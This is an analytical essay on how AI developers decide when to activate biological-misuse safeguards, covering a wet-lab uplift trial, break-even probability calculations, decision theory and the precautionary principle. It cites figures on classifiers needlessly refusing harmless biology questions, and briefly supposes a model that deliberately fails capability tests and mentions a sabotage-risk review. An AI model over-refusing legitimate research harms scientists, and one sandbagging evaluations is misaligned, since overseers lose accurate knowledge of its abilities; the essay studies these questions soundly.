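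Testers can quickly settle whether a model is dangerous in cybersecurity because they can carry out a real cyberattack on their own machines without hurting anyone. They can't do the equivalent with a biological weapon. Safeguards added as a precaution in cybersecurity may therefore last only until the investigation is finished, while those in biology can stay in place for years.

### What a laboratory trial found

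In February 2026 Karnofsky, who was by then working on Anthropic's policy, wrote that the company still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high, nine months after the activation and despite a well-resourced randomized controlled trial. He did not name the trial and described its results as forthcoming. The eight-week study by Hong and colleagues is the best match, but they had published it six days earlier, so he may have meant another trial.

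This trial is a fairly direct check on the 2025 decisions. Participants with AI could use Claude Opus 4 itself, OpenAI's o3, which is from the same family as ChatGPT agent, and, for the last two weeks, GPT-5. The organisers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it on the three core tasks. Only about 6% of participants finished them, and those with AI did no better than those without.

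On individual tasks, the models were more useful for growing human cells than for assembling pieces of DNA. In the cell task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet-only group, a difference that just missed statistical significance. Among people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, the gap was wider (79.7% against 62.5%) and was significant. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. In the DNA task, people with AI placed their first orders sooner but were no more likely to order the right things, because the models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials.

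Anthropic's planning exercise had suggested that Opus 4 raised novices' grades for a written plan to about two and a half times what they would otherwise be. Using a statistical model fitted after seeing the data, Hong and colleagues estimated the effect on finishing the core laboratory tasks at 1.32 times, with a 95% range from 0.69 to 2.35. The whole range is below 2.8, the ratio that Anthropic considered acceptable. The comparison is rough because Hong and colleagues measured success at the bench rather than grades for a plan. But Anthropic called written exercises much weaker stand-ins for the real world, and said it had used a similar threshold for them to be conservative.

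This is reasonable evidence that Opus 4 was below the threshold for novices, but it is not enough to be confident. The participants had only four hours of training in using the models, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture. A determined attacker might learn to use the models much better. On the other hand, the trial supplied a working laboratory and all the materials, and it did not require anyone to combine the separate tasks into one project, so a real attacker would face obstacles that the participants did not.

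AI helped novices more with work done entirely on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices answered about 5% of questions correctly with the internet alone and over 17% with AI. The gain was especially large in a programming task about designing DNA fragments, though AI made little difference on long written virology questions. The models gave novices knowledge they would otherwise have lacked, but the laboratory trial suggests that much of this advantage disappears in hands-on work.

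The trial surprised the experts but did not change their views of the danger much. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports a survey of 77 people, some of them biologists or biosecurity experts and others forecasters with a strong record. Before the results came out, the median respondent expected 27% of the AI group to finish the core tasks, about five times the true figure. The survey also asked how likely people were to cause a disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose, that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion in damage. Among the 65 who answered again after seeing the results, the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Thirty did not change their answer, and nine raised it.

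When the respondents considered a hypothetical future trial in which AI made novices five times as likely to succeed, their median probability of an outbreak rose to 0.7%. They believed that laboratory skill matters, but that a large change in it would change the risk much less.

### The grey zone

Karnofsky uses the term "grey zone" for the situation Anthropic found itself in after May 2025. A developer in the grey zone can no longer make a good case that its model's risk is low, but it also can't convince most other people that the risk is high. He thinks the early safety policies, which he helped design, were wrong to assume a single line between low and high risk. He now believes the grey zone may be vast and expects developers to spend a long time in it.

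To show that risk is low, a developer needs tests that its model fails, but models now pass most written biology tests. To show that risk is high, the developer needs something like a laboratory trial that finds a large effect. Luca Righetti, who helped run the 2025 trial, writes in METR's *Five lessons from AI biology RCT* (2026) that it cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year. Companies released four new frontier models during the eight weeks of laboratory work, so the results of such a trial apply to models that developers have already replaced.

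Better trials could narrow the gap. Righetti proposes running one about every six months and using it to check the cheaper tests that developers run on each new model. He thinks this would be safe only if a company can still tighten its safeguards after release, which is impossible once it has published the model's weights. Even frequent trials with novices would leave out experts, who are harder to recruit and whose original work is harder to grade.

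Evaluations of AI research ability also have a grey zone. In February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 could not do the work of a junior AI researcher, another of its thresholds, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgments than it would like. Rather than rely on those judgments alone, it directly examined the risk that the model would sabotage the company's work and published a report on it.

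A developer can also find it convenient to leave the question of danger unresolved if a finding of danger would commit it to safeguards it can't put in place. This was not a problem for the biology safeguards in 2025, because both companies had them ready or nearly ready.

### Whether acting early was right

The trial did not show that the companies were wrong to add safeguards, because a precaution can be sensible even if the danger turns out to be small. In May 2025 Anthropic had a model that more than doubled novices' grades for a weapons plan, and most experts in the later survey would have expected it to help in the laboratory too.

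The trial did not show that the trigger was justified either. OpenAI's decision to activate safeguards was cautious, but it contained little assessment of risk. Failing to rule out danger is informative only if tests usually can rule it out for harmless models, and by mid-2025 a test could easily fail to do so because it was too easy. Supporters still sometimes describe the activations as evidence of good risk assessment. *Risky Business*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological dangers, lists OpenAI's decision under "Proactive Risk Assessment" and praises the company for acting without definitive evidence.

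By the time of GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI was routinely treating its recent models as High in biology. Anthropic gave Claude Sonnet 5.5 the same chemical and biological protections as Claude Opus 5, according to its *Transparency Hub*. If nearly every new model triggers safeguards, people can't use the trigger to identify which models are more dangerous. They still could to some extent in May 2025, when Anthropic gave the stronger protections to Opus 4 but not to Sonnet 4.

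The protections are also hard to remove. Anthropic said it might withdraw them from Opus 4, but it would first have had to confidently rule out the danger, which it had been unable to do. The existing written tests would not get harder, so unless developers create better ones, safeguards that start as a temporary precaution will tend to become permanent for every later model of similar ability.

The better argument for acting early is that it gives a company time to prepare. Righetti points out that good classifiers probably took teams of engineers months to build, so a company that waits for a trial to show danger will have nothing ready when the result arrives. Using the safeguards early also lets it fix their faults while less depends on them. Karnofsky believes that Anthropic's models became much harder to jailbreak on these topics than they would have been without the policy, because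 the work needed many teams with other priorities to cooperate. This argument is persuasive, but it does not depend much on the test results, since a company could have reached the same conclusion by noticing how quickly its models were improving.

The strength of the argument also depends on how much the safeguards interfere with harmless use. OpenAI set its monitor to catch as many dangerous conversations as possible and accepted that it would block some harmless ones. On a set of difficult examples, the monitor caught 84% of the conversations it should have caught, and 35% of those it flagged were harmless. That second figure could be lower in ordinary use, because ordinary questions are easier to classify, or higher, because people who want a weapon are far rarer. In one round of testing, people with relevant doctorates reported 25 cases where the system had been needlessly cautious about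 safe biology.

Anthropic expected its classifiers to affect only a narrow range of conversations and to raise its computing costs moderately. Karnofsky says he is quite uncertain whether resistance to jailbreaks on a few topics was worth all the effort the company put into it, and he worries that the focus on guarding the model weights drew attention away from more ordinary security work.

Scientists lose more from refusals as models become more useful for research. Both companies planned to reduce this loss by giving vetted users fuller access. Anthropic offered exemptions to organisations that it already had a relationship with and that had passed checks on their legitimacy, security and past conduct. A large company or university laboratory can probably meet those conditions. But the safeguards would still block legitimate questions from a student or small laboratory without such a relationship,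 because of a danger that nobody has yet been able to confirm or rule out.

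## The probability that a safeguard decision implies

Whether it is worth blocking a student's legitimate question depends partly on how likely the danger is. We may not know that probability, but we can calculate how high it would have to be to justify the safeguard from the size of the safeguard's downsides, the size of the harm, and the share of that harm the safeguard prevents.

### The break-even point

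Let $p$ be the probability that a model without the safeguard causes a catastrophe in a given year, and let $L$ be the loss if it does. Without the safeguard, the expected loss is $pL$. A safeguard that costs $C$ a year and prevents a fraction $r$ of the loss leaves an expected loss of $(1-r)pL$, and the developer also has to pay $C$. Adding the safeguard is better when

$$C + (1-r)pL < pL$$

Subtracting $(1-r)pL$ from both sides leaves $C < rpL$. The safeguard is therefore worth having when

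$$p > \frac{C}{rL}$$

Suppose a set of filters costs $50 million a year in staff, computing power and lost customers. Suppose also that the filters would prevent half of the expected damage from a catastrophe that would cost $100 billion. Then the break-even probability is

$$\frac{50 \text{ million}}{0.5 \times 100 \text{ billion}} = 0.001$$

or 0.1% a year. A developer who thinks the chance of catastrophe is 1 in 500 a year should add the filters, and one who thinks it is 1 in 5,000 should not.

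The break-even probability depends heavily on the inputs. If the cost could be anywhere from $20 million to $200 million, the share prevented from 20% to 80%, and the loss from $10 billion to $1 trillion, it could be as low as 0.0025% or as high as 10%. Most of this 4,000-fold spread comes from the size of the loss.

The formula also doesn't show whether to release the model at all, since it only compares releasing it with and without the safeguard. At a 5% yearly chance of catastrophe, the filters in the example would easily pay for themselves. But the expected loss with the filters in place would still be $2.5 billion a year, which might be a good reason not to release the model.

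Doctors have a very similar rule. *How do physicians decide to treat* gives the example of a patient with a sore throat, whose doctor may prescribe antibiotics without being sure that the infection is bacterial. Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer worked out in the 1970s how sure the doctor needs to be. As Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, set out their result, the doctor should treat when the probability of disease is above

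$$P_t = \frac{1}{1 + B/H}$$

Here $B$ is the net benefit of treating someone who has the disease, and $H$ is the net harm of treating someone who doesn't. An unnecessary safeguard does harm $C$, and a necessary one brings a net benefit of $rL - C$, so the doctors' formula gives $C/(rL)$ again.

Djulbegovic and colleagues warn that analysts can count the same uncertainty twice when the event that defines the disease, such as a new blood clot, is also the outcome that the treatment is meant to prevent. An analyst of AI risk could make a similar mistake by multiplying the probability of misuse by an average loss that already allows for the chance that nobody misuses the model. This is why $L$ has to be the loss if the catastrophe happens.

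The formula can also work backwards, from a decision to a belief. If the cost figures are right, adding the filters is reasonable only if the developer puts the chance of catastrophe above 0.1% a year, which is the decision's implied probability. Medical researchers have used the doctors' formula similarly. *Determinants of referral for suspected coronary artery disease* applies it to explain when doctors refer patients for heart tests, though Pauker and Kassirer designed it to tell doctors what they should do.

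Government agencies do this kind of calculation when they can't measure a rule's benefits. Sunstein (2014), in *The Limits of Quantification*, recommends that they ask how large the benefits would have to be to justify the costs, which he calls breakeven analysis. *Using Probabilistic Terrorism Risk Modeling For Regulatory Benefit-Cost Analysis*, from the research organisation RAND, applies the method to a proposed rule on the documents travellers need at US land borders. RAND judged that the data and methods for estimating the benefits of such security rules were inadequate for an ordinary cost-benefit analysis.

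Sunstein (2013) points out in *Nonquantifiable* that a break-even figure is most useful when the agency knows an upper or lower bound for the missing quantity. If everyone agrees that a catastrophe is at least 1% likely each year, the filters are worth having and nobody needs a better estimate. AI developers rarely have a bound that clear. The forecasters and biology experts surveyed by Parry, Williams and colleagues gave a median probability of 0.2% that people would cause a very large disease outbreak in 2028. That is above the break-even point in the example, but it covers every accident and attack, including those that don't involve AI. Only the part that comes from one developer's model without the filters belongs in $p$.

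### Adding a test

Under the trigger approach, the developer waits for a test result before deciding. A test of this kind provides evidence about the model's capability, so the probability of harm has to be split in two. Assume that the model can cause the catastrophe only if it has the dangerous capability. Then

$$p = q \times h$$

where $q$ is the probability that the model has the capability, and $h$ is the yearly chance of catastrophe if it does.

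Suppose the developer thinks before testing that there is a 10% chance that the model has the capability. The test detects the capability 90% of the time when it is there, but it also gives a false alarm for 30% of models that lack it. Now imagine 1,000 models like this one:

- 100 have the capability, and the test catches 90 of them and misses 10.
- 900 lack it, and the test gives a false alarm for 270 and clears 630.
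- Of the 360 models that test positive, 90 have the capability, which is 25%.
- Of the 640 that test negative, 10 have the capability, which is about 1.6%.

After a positive result, the yearly chance of catastrophe is 25% of $h$. The filters are worth their cost if this is above 0.1%, so $h$ has to be above

$$\frac{0.1\%}{0.25} = 0.4\%$$

After a negative result, the yearly chance of catastrophe is only about 1.6% of $h$. Leaving the filters out is reasonable if this is below 0.1%, so $h$ has to be below

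$$\frac{0.1\%}{0.015625} = 6.4\%$$

Adding safeguards only after a positive result is therefore the right rule when the yearly chance of catastrophe, given the capability, is between 0.4% and 6.4%. If the chance is lower, the developer shouldn't add the filters even after a positive result. If it is higher, the developer should add them whatever the result.

So critics are right that the trigger rule implies a judgment about probability, but the judgment is vague because the top of the range is 16 times the bottom. Two developers with the same costs and the same test could both follow the rule even if one thought a catastrophe was ten times as likely as the other did. A calibrated estimate would be much more informative. Events that a calibrated forecaster calls 1% likely happen about 1% of the time, and nobody can get such a forecast from the range.

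The rule also implies that the developer accepts some risk. In the example, a developer that leaves the filters out after a negative result may be accepting up to a 0.1% chance per year of a $100 billion loss. SaferAI, a nonprofit that assesses developers' risk management, similarly argues that capability thresholds contain a hidden risk tolerance.

The assumption that harm requires the capability may be wrong. OpenAI's specialists thought that ChatGPT agent would mostly help people with laboratory experience, while the threshold was about novices. If a model below the threshold can still help a trained biologist do harm, a negative result is less reassuring and the upper limit of 6.4% is too high.

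The 10% starting probability also affects whether a test is worth doing. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), Pauker and Kassirer derived a "testing" threshold for the probability of disease, below which the doctor should neither test nor treat, and a "test-treatment" threshold, above which the doctor should treat without testing. Between them, the doctor should test and follow the result. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* explains how these two thresholds replace the single one when an imperfect test is available, and how to calculate them from the test's accuracy.

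The same calculation works for the filters. If $h$ is 1%, a developer without a test should add them when the model is more than 10% likely to have the capability, because 10% of 1% is 0.1%. A probability of 10% is the same as odds of 1 to 9. A positive result triples the odds, because it is three times as common among models with the capability (90% against 30%), so it raises starting odds of 1 to 27, or about 3.6%, to the break-even point. A negative result divides the odds by seven (10% against 70%), so it lowers starting odds of 7 to 9, or about 44%, to the same point. The trigger rule therefore makes sense for any starting probability between about 3.6% and 44%.

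These calculations assume that testing has no drawbacks. Pauker and Kassirer allowed for the risk that a test can hurt the patient. A capability test costs money and may delay a release, which would narrow the range of probabilities in which testing is worthwhile.

### How informative the test has to be

The trigger rule makes sense only if the test result is evidence of whether the model has the capability. Suppose that 30% of models test positive whether or not they have it. The developer should then still believe, after either result, that the model has a 10% chance of having the capability. The filters are worth adding after either result if $h$ is above 1%, and after neither if it is below 1%. Acting differently on the two results would be no better than choosing at random.

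Most tests lie somewhere between useless and perfect. This table keeps the 10% starting probability and the 90% detection rate but changes the rate of false alarms:

| False alarms | Probability of capability after a positive | After a negative | Values of *h* for which the trigger rule makes sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 1.1% | 0.1% to 9.1% |
| 30% | 25% | 1.6% | 0.4% to 6.4% |
| 80% | 11% | 5.3% | 0.9% to 1.9% |
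| 90% | 10% | 10% | Only 1%, where either choice is equally good |

A worse test gives a narrower range because a weak result should sway only someone who was already close to the break-even point. The narrower range is therefore not a more precise estimate of risk, though it may look like one.

The top row corresponds to the assumption in Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*. They put dangers on a single scale and assume that a model always fails a test for a danger beyond its ability, so there are no false alarms. In their model, the detection rate isn't a fixed number like 90%. If $y^*$ is the threshold, $y$ is the model's true level of danger and $s(u)$ is the sensitivity of the tests at each level $u$, the probability of detecting that the model has crossed the threshold is

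$$1 - \exp\left(-\int_{y^*}^{y} s(u)\,du\right)$$

Testers will almost certainly miss a model that is only just over the threshold. If the tests are equally sensitive at every level and detect 90% of models at a certain distance above the threshold, they detect only about 68% at half that distance. A negative result may therefore be least reliable in the cases that are already hardest to judge. Bova and colleagues also say that these detection probabilities will usually be difficult to measure accurately.

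Written biology tests are probably closer to the lower rows of the table. Righetti, whose laboratory trial found little benefit to novices, believes that a model that fails a dangerous capability test is likely to be safe, but that one that passes isn't necessarily dangerous. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reports his view and gives the example of a model that can answer questions about biology but can't help a non-expert create a weapon. Such a test has a high detection rate and a high rate of false alarms. Since nearly all leading models now pass, developers mostly see positive results, which are less informative than negative ones.

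Precautionary activation can even follow a test that provides no evidence about the capability. Suppose unclear results are just as common among models with the capability as among those without it. After an unclear result, the developer should still think that there is a 10% chance of the capability, so adding the filters is reasonable only if $h$ is above 1%. The decision then depends on what the developer believed before the test and on how bad the harm would be. If the evidence in 2025 was this uninformative, Anthropic's decision on Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's on ChatGPT agent depended on the same two things.

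### Wald's theorem

Critics of the trigger approach could argue more generally that every sensible way of choosing safeguards is equivalent to using some set of probabilities. A theorem by the statistician Abraham Wald supports a version of this claim.

The example shows how the theorem works. Let the yearly chance of catastrophe be 1% if the model has the capability and zero if it doesn't, and use the original test. The table gives the average yearly cost of four rules in millions of dollars, including both the filters and the expected damage:

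| Rule | Model has the capability | Model lacks it |
|---|---|---|
| Never add the filters | 1,000 | 0 |
| Always add them | 550 | 50 |
| Add them after a positive | 595 | 15 |
| Add them after a negative | 955 | 35 |

Adding the filters after a negative result is worse in both columns than adding them after a positive one, so nobody who accepts these costs should do it. In *Statistical Decision Theory*, Rougier (2017) says that one rule dominates another if it is never worse and sometimes better, and that a rule is admissible if no other rule dominates it. The first three rules in the table are admissible.

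Under Wald's complete class theorem, when a problem has a finite number of possible situations and a finite loss in each, every admissible rule is the best rule for someone with a particular set of probabilities for those situations. *On Extended Admissible Procedures and their Nonstandard Bayes Risk* (Duanmu and Roy, 2016) explains that, conversely, a rule is admissible if it is best for someone who gives every situation some chance. In the example, adding the filters only after a positive result is best for anyone who puts the chance of the capability between 3.6% and 44%. Never adding them is best below that range, and always adding them is best above it.

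Rougier gives a geometric proof for the case with two situations. Each rule is a point on a graph, with its loss in one situation on the horizontal axis and its loss in the other on the vertical axis. If the decision-maker can choose between rules by lottery, the available points fill the area between the original ones. The admissible rules lie on the lower-left edge of this area. At each of these points, a straight line can touch the area without cutting into it, and its slope gives the probabilities that make the rule best.

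The proof depends on lotteries between actions. In an example from *Complete Class*, an essay on the theorem, one action is worth 2 in each of two possible worlds, another is worth 1 in the first world and 10 in the second, and a third is worth 10 in the first and 1 in the second. Neither of the other two dominates the action worth 2, yet no probabilities make it the best choice. A coin toss between the other two does dominate it, because the toss is worth 5.5 on average in both worlds.

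The theorem also assumes that someone has already put a number on the loss in every situation, which is much of what people disagree about in AI safety. The connection can fail if there are infinitely many situations, as there would be if a model's ability could take any value on a continuous scale. Some admissible rules then don't correspond to any ordinary set of probabilities. Extra conditions can restore the connection, for example that the range of situations is closed and bounded and that losses change smoothly across it. *Admissibility is Bayes optimality with infinitesimals* (Duanmu, Roy and Schrittesser, 2021) restores it without such conditions, but only by allowing probabilities that are above zero and smaller than any ordinary positive number. No regulator could compare a probability like that with a risk limit. In practice, an analyst can avoid the problem by dividing ability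 into a few levels.

Even when all the conditions hold, the theorem shows only that a developer who follows an admissible rule acts as if it had probabilities, not that it should estimate them. *Winning isn't enough*, an essay by AI safety researchers, points out that the probabilities that would justify a person's decisions "might have nothing to do with the beliefs" that the person consciously holds. A developer could also reach an admissible rule by a method that uses no single probability.

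Admissibility is also a low standard. Suppose the developer adds a situation to the list in which the model has the capability but deliberately fails the test every time, as Mowshowitz worried that GPT-6.2 Astra might. Adding the filters only after a negative result would then cost 550 in this situation, while adding them only after a positive would cost 1,000. The rule that looked absurd is now admissible, and it would suit someone worried mainly about models that hide their abilities. A long enough list of possibilities can justify almost any rule, so the fact that some set of probabilities would justify the trigger approach isn't a serious criticism of it. The narrower calculation, with stated costs and a stated test, is more informative.

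### Other explanations for the same decision

The narrower calculation also has problems, because an outsider sees only the developer's decision to add a safeguard. The developer may never have put a dollar value on the harm. In the original example without a test, one developer might add the filters because it thinks a $100 billion catastrophe has a 0.2% chance of happening each year. Another might think the chance is only 0.02% but regard the catastrophe as ten times as bad, perhaps because it puts a higher value on each life. Both would be right to add the filters, although their probabilities differ by a factor of ten.

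The break-even probability also depends on whose losses the developer counts. If it would have to pay only $5 billion of the damage and ignored everyone else's losses, its break-even probability would be 2% a year instead of 0.1%. It might then decline the filters even if it thought there was a 1% chance of disaster each year, because it expected other people to bear most of the losses. An outsider might mistake that decision for confidence that the model was safe.

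Doctors have not solved this problem either. *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* reports no consensus on the best way to determine the probability at which a doctor should start treatment, which depends on how each doctor and patient weighs the risks and benefits. But doctors have trials that measure how well drugs work and how often they cause side effects, while AI developers have much less evidence about how many attackers their filters would stop.

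Economists have a more fundamental version of this objection. Tsakas (2025) explains that an observer can infer people's beliefs from their ordinary choices only by assuming that they value outcomes in the same way whatever turns out to be true. In his example, a neurological condition has left a man paralysed, and nobody knows whether he will recover within a year. If the man's wife values extra money more in one case than in the other, the bets she accepts on his recovery will reflect that difference as well as her opinion of his chances. Similarly, a company that would go bankrupt after a catastrophe may care little about how much money it would have in that case, so low spending on safeguards doesn't prove that it thinks the danger is small.

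A developer's safeguard decisions may also be inconsistent with each other. Suppose it adds the $50 million filters but refuses to spend another $10 million on account checks that would prevent a further 20% of the original expected damage. Adding the filters makes sense only if the yearly chance of catastrophe is above 0.1%, but refusing the checks makes sense only if it is below 0.05%, so no single probability justifies both decisions. This can easily happen in a company where different teams control different budgets, or where one group recommends safeguards and another decides whether to pay for them.

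Individual doctors don't follow the formula reliably either. Djulbegovic and colleagues report that its thresholds have typically seemed implausibly far from those doctors use in practice. One possible reason they give is that people often don't maximise expected benefit. But inconsistency isn't a reason to abandon the calculation, which may be most useful to a critic or a board member when it reveals two decisions that can't both be right. The company then has to correct one of them or explain what the figures left out.

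The developer may have had motives other than reducing risk. *A Method to Describe Physician Decision Thresholds* (1992), a study of how doctors diagnose heart disease from treadmill tests, concludes that factors other than the probability of disease may affect their decisions. An AI company might add safeguards to protect its reputation, reassure business customers or discourage new regulation. If these benefits were worth $40 million a year in the example, the filters' net cost would be $10 million and the break-even probability would fall to 0.02%. If they were worth $50 million or more, the filters would be worth adding even if the model were harmless, so the decision would imply nothing about risk.

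Using its protections early on Claude Opus 4 also gave Anthropic practice that would help with later models. That practice would be valuable even if Opus 4 posed no danger, so the decision doesn't imply that Anthropic put the model's risk above any particular level.

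## Whether precaution can do without probabilities

Developers often describe their safeguards as a precaution, which suggests that they can respond sensibly to a threat without estimating its probability. Regulators have debated this idea for decades as the precautionary principle. Part of its appeal comes from past cases in which officials ignored early warnings, such as those linking asbestos to lung disease, because nobody had proved the connection. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* recounts that proof often came too late to prevent severe damage.

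### Weak and strong versions

The best-known weak version of the precautionary principle is in the 1992 United Nations Rio Declaration, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no excuse for postponing "cost-effective measures" against serious or irreversible environmental damage. About 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists drew up a stronger version, the Wingspread statement, in 1998. It calls for precautionary measures even when the science is unsettled and places the burden of proof on whoever wants to carry out an activity.

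OpenAI's reasoning about ChatGPT agent was close to the weak version, since the company did not treat its lack of definitive evidence of danger as a reason to delay safeguards. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy was closer to the strong version, because it required Anthropic to show that a model was far enough below the threshold before leaving out the stronger safeguards. But the Wingspread statement also calls for an open and democratic process that includes the people affected, whereas Anthropic itself judged whether its evidence was sufficient.

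Shifting the burden of proof changes companies' incentives to study the dangers of their products. If a product counts as safe until someone shows otherwise, its maker may prefer not to investigate. Sachs, in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, defends the strong precautionary principle partly because it directs firms to research those dangers before anyone gets hurt.

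Developers still need a way to choose a safeguard and to decide when a threat is too far-fetched to act on. Philosophers have tried to turn the precautionary principle into a rule for making both decisions.

### Choosing by the worst case

The simplest candidate is maximin, which means choosing the option whose worst possible outcome is best. It requires a ranking of outcomes but no probabilities. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example in which one option is worth 7 in a good scenario and 6 in a bad one, while another is worth 15 or 5. Following maximin means choosing the first, which gives up a possible gain of 8 to avoid a possible loss of 1. This choice would be absurd if the bad scenario had only a 1% chance.

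In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner defended maximin for a narrower class of decisions. He borrowed from John Rawls, who had used similar reasoning about justice, and set four conditions:

- Nobody can know how likely the outcomes are, or any estimate is extremely insecure.
- The decision-makers care relatively little about what they could gain beyond the minimum that maximin guarantees.
- The options that maximin rejects have unacceptable outcomes.
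- The outcomes under consideration are realistic.

Buying insurance fits these conditions well, because the householder gives up a modest premium and avoids ruin. Gardiner thought that climate change might fit too, and that disagreements about climate policy are often about whether the conditions hold.

AI misuse meets the first condition if Koessler and colleagues are right that risk estimates are highly unreliable. Whether it meets the second depends on the precaution. A company may not mind losing a narrow range of biology conversations, but if the only sure protection is to withhold the model, the company gives up all the benefits the model could bring.

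The third condition causes more trouble, because the cautious option has to guarantee an acceptable result and most AI safeguards guarantee nothing. Take the filters from the earlier example, which cost $50 million a year, and a catastrophe that would cost $100 billion. Suppose that the filters would stop some attempts to cause it but not others. The losses in millions of dollars are then:

| | Nobody tries | An attempt the filters would stop | An attempt they would miss |
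|---|---|---|---|
| No filters | 0 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Filters | 50 | 50 | 100,050 |

The worst case with the filters is $50 million worse than the worst case without them, so a developer who followed maximin would leave them out. The same goes for any safeguard that makes a catastrophe less likely without ruling it out or making it smaller. Maximin can justify withholding the model if that would prevent the catastrophe, but it is a poor guide to the filters, account checks and monitoring that developers use.

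Minimax regret, another rule that needs no probabilities, gives the opposite advice. An option's regret in a given situation is how much worse it turns out than the best option would have, and the rule is to choose the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson illustrates the difference with a dying lake. Adding iron acetate might save the lake, but it might be unnecessary or useless, and it would harm animals that drink the water. Maximin rules out the treatment because it could lead to the worst outcome, a dead lake and harmed animals. Minimax regret favors the treatment because the largest regret would come from failing to save a lake that the treatment could have saved.

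In the filter example, a developer could regret at most $50 million if it adds the filters and nearly $100 billion if it doesn't. Minimax regret therefore favours the filters. But it would favour them at any price up to $50 billion a year, even if the chance of an attempt were one in a billion, since an attempt counts in full once it is on the list of situations. Both rules avoid probabilities by giving great power to whoever decides what is on the list, which is why Gardiner needed his condition that outcomes be realistic.

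### The charge of paralysis

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003) that strong precaution fails for a more basic reason. It "leads in no direction at all", he writes, because every step, including doing nothing, creates some risk to health or the environment. A company that must avoid any unproven danger cannot release a model without biology filters, because someone might use it to make a weapon, but it cannot release one with filters either, because they might delay vaccine research.

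One reply is that hardly anyone defends a principle this sweeping. In the Cato Institute's *Paralyzing Principle*, Sunstein describes the strong version as not limited to serious or irreversible damage, but most formulations have that limit. Alan Randall, who has written a book on risk and precaution, adds that the argument works only if the dangers of acting and of not acting are about equal, and that in the historical cases they usually weren't. Sachs also denies that the strong principle ignores trade-offs.

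These replies weaken Sunstein's objection but don't remove it. Delaying a vaccine in a pandemic could be catastrophic, so a principle limited to catastrophes still applies to the danger of delay as well as the danger that the delay is meant to prevent. Showing that these dangers are unequal normally requires considering how likely each one is as well as how bad.

In a book published around 2015, Daniel Steel tried to make the comparison without numerical probabilities. Each version of his principle has three parts: a harm, a level of knowledge about whether the activity would cause it, and a precaution to take when both conditions hold. These parts must be in proportion. Steel's consistency requirement is that a version must not recommend against its own precaution. His efficiency requirement is that people should choose the cheapest precaution that passes this test.

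The level of knowledge required to justify precaution can be demanding or very easy to meet. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* gives two examples: precedents indicate that the technology causes the harm, or nobody has proved beyond reasonable doubt that it doesn't. The second is much like an evaluation failing to rule out a dangerous capability.

The easy condition leads to Sunstein's problem when applied to biology filters. Nobody has proved that an AI model won't help an attacker cause a pandemic, or that filters won't block the research that would have stopped one. A developer who took "not disproved" as sufficient would have to both add the filters and avoid them. Steel fixes the level of safety first, then chooses the least demanding level of knowledge that avoids such contradictions.

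Anthropic could have required test evidence that Claude Opus 4 improved novices' work on a weapons plan before applying safeguards. It had that evidence, but no comparable evidence that narrow filters would cause a catastrophe. Steel's approach therefore fairly clearly supports using the filters in May 2025, without an estimate of risk. That could change as researchers come to depend on the models and as evidence accumulates about the work that filters block.

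Sunstein also objects that weak versions are trivial, because nobody demands complete proof before acting. Steel answers that even a weak version limits how people may decide. It rules out a regulator's insisting on a cost-benefit analysis when nobody can supply the probabilities, because that lets uncertainty cause delay. Opponents of regulation have also often pointed to gaps in the proof when there was already some evidence of harm, which counts against Sunstein's claim.

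### Peterson's theorem

The philosopher Martin Peterson argued in 2006 that the precautionary principle is incoherent as a rule for choosing between actions. He proved that even a mild version contradicts other requirements that most people would accept. *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?* (Boyer-Kassem, 2017) sets out the stronger of Peterson's two theorems.

Peterson assumes that people can say which outcomes are more likely, though they can't give probabilities. Some outcomes are so bad that he calls them fatal. The theorem has four premises:

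- **Precaution.** If one act is more likely than another to lead to a fatal outcome, people should prefer the other. This applies only if the fatal outcomes are equally bad, neither is negligibly unlikely, and the difference in likelihood is large enough.
- **Archimedes.** If a nonfatal outcome becomes more likely relative to a better one, some reduction in the likelihood of a fatal outcome exactly makes up for it.
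- **Dominance.** People should not prefer an act to one that turns out at least as well in every possible situation.
- **Total order.** People can compare every pair of acts, and their preferences never run in a circle.

Boyer-Kassem illustrates the Archimedes premise with two acts. The first has a 25% chance each of gaining 10, gaining 5, losing 5 and losing 10. The second has a 15% chance each of gaining or losing 10, and a 35% chance each of gaining or losing 5. Both are worth zero on average, so someone who weighs gains against losses in the usual way is indifferent between them. But if losing 10 is fatal and a difference of ten percentage points is large enough for the precaution premise to apply, anyone who accepts that premise must prefer the second act, which contradicts the indifference.

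Boyer-Kassem accepts that the argument is valid but rejects its premises. People who believe in precaution think that no ordinary gain can make up for a higher chance of a fatal outcome. In his view, they would never have accepted the Archimedes condition, so its conflict with precaution is no surprise.

He also points out that Peterson's framework requires a full list of possible outcomes. Some defenders of precaution care most about harms that nobody has thought of, such as the damage to the ozone layer, which nobody foresaw when manufacturers began using the chemicals that caused it. Dangers from AI may be similar, and designers cannot build a capability test for a danger they have not imagined.

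His last objection is to the precaution premise itself, under which people compare only the most likely fatal outcome of each act. In his example, engineers can repair a leaking nuclear plant in two ways. Suppose, for illustration, that the first repair could kill the team in only one way, with a 10% chance, and the second could kill them in six ways, each with a 3% chance, for a total of 18%. Peterson's premise favours the second repair because 3% is less than 10%, but any cautious person would choose the first.

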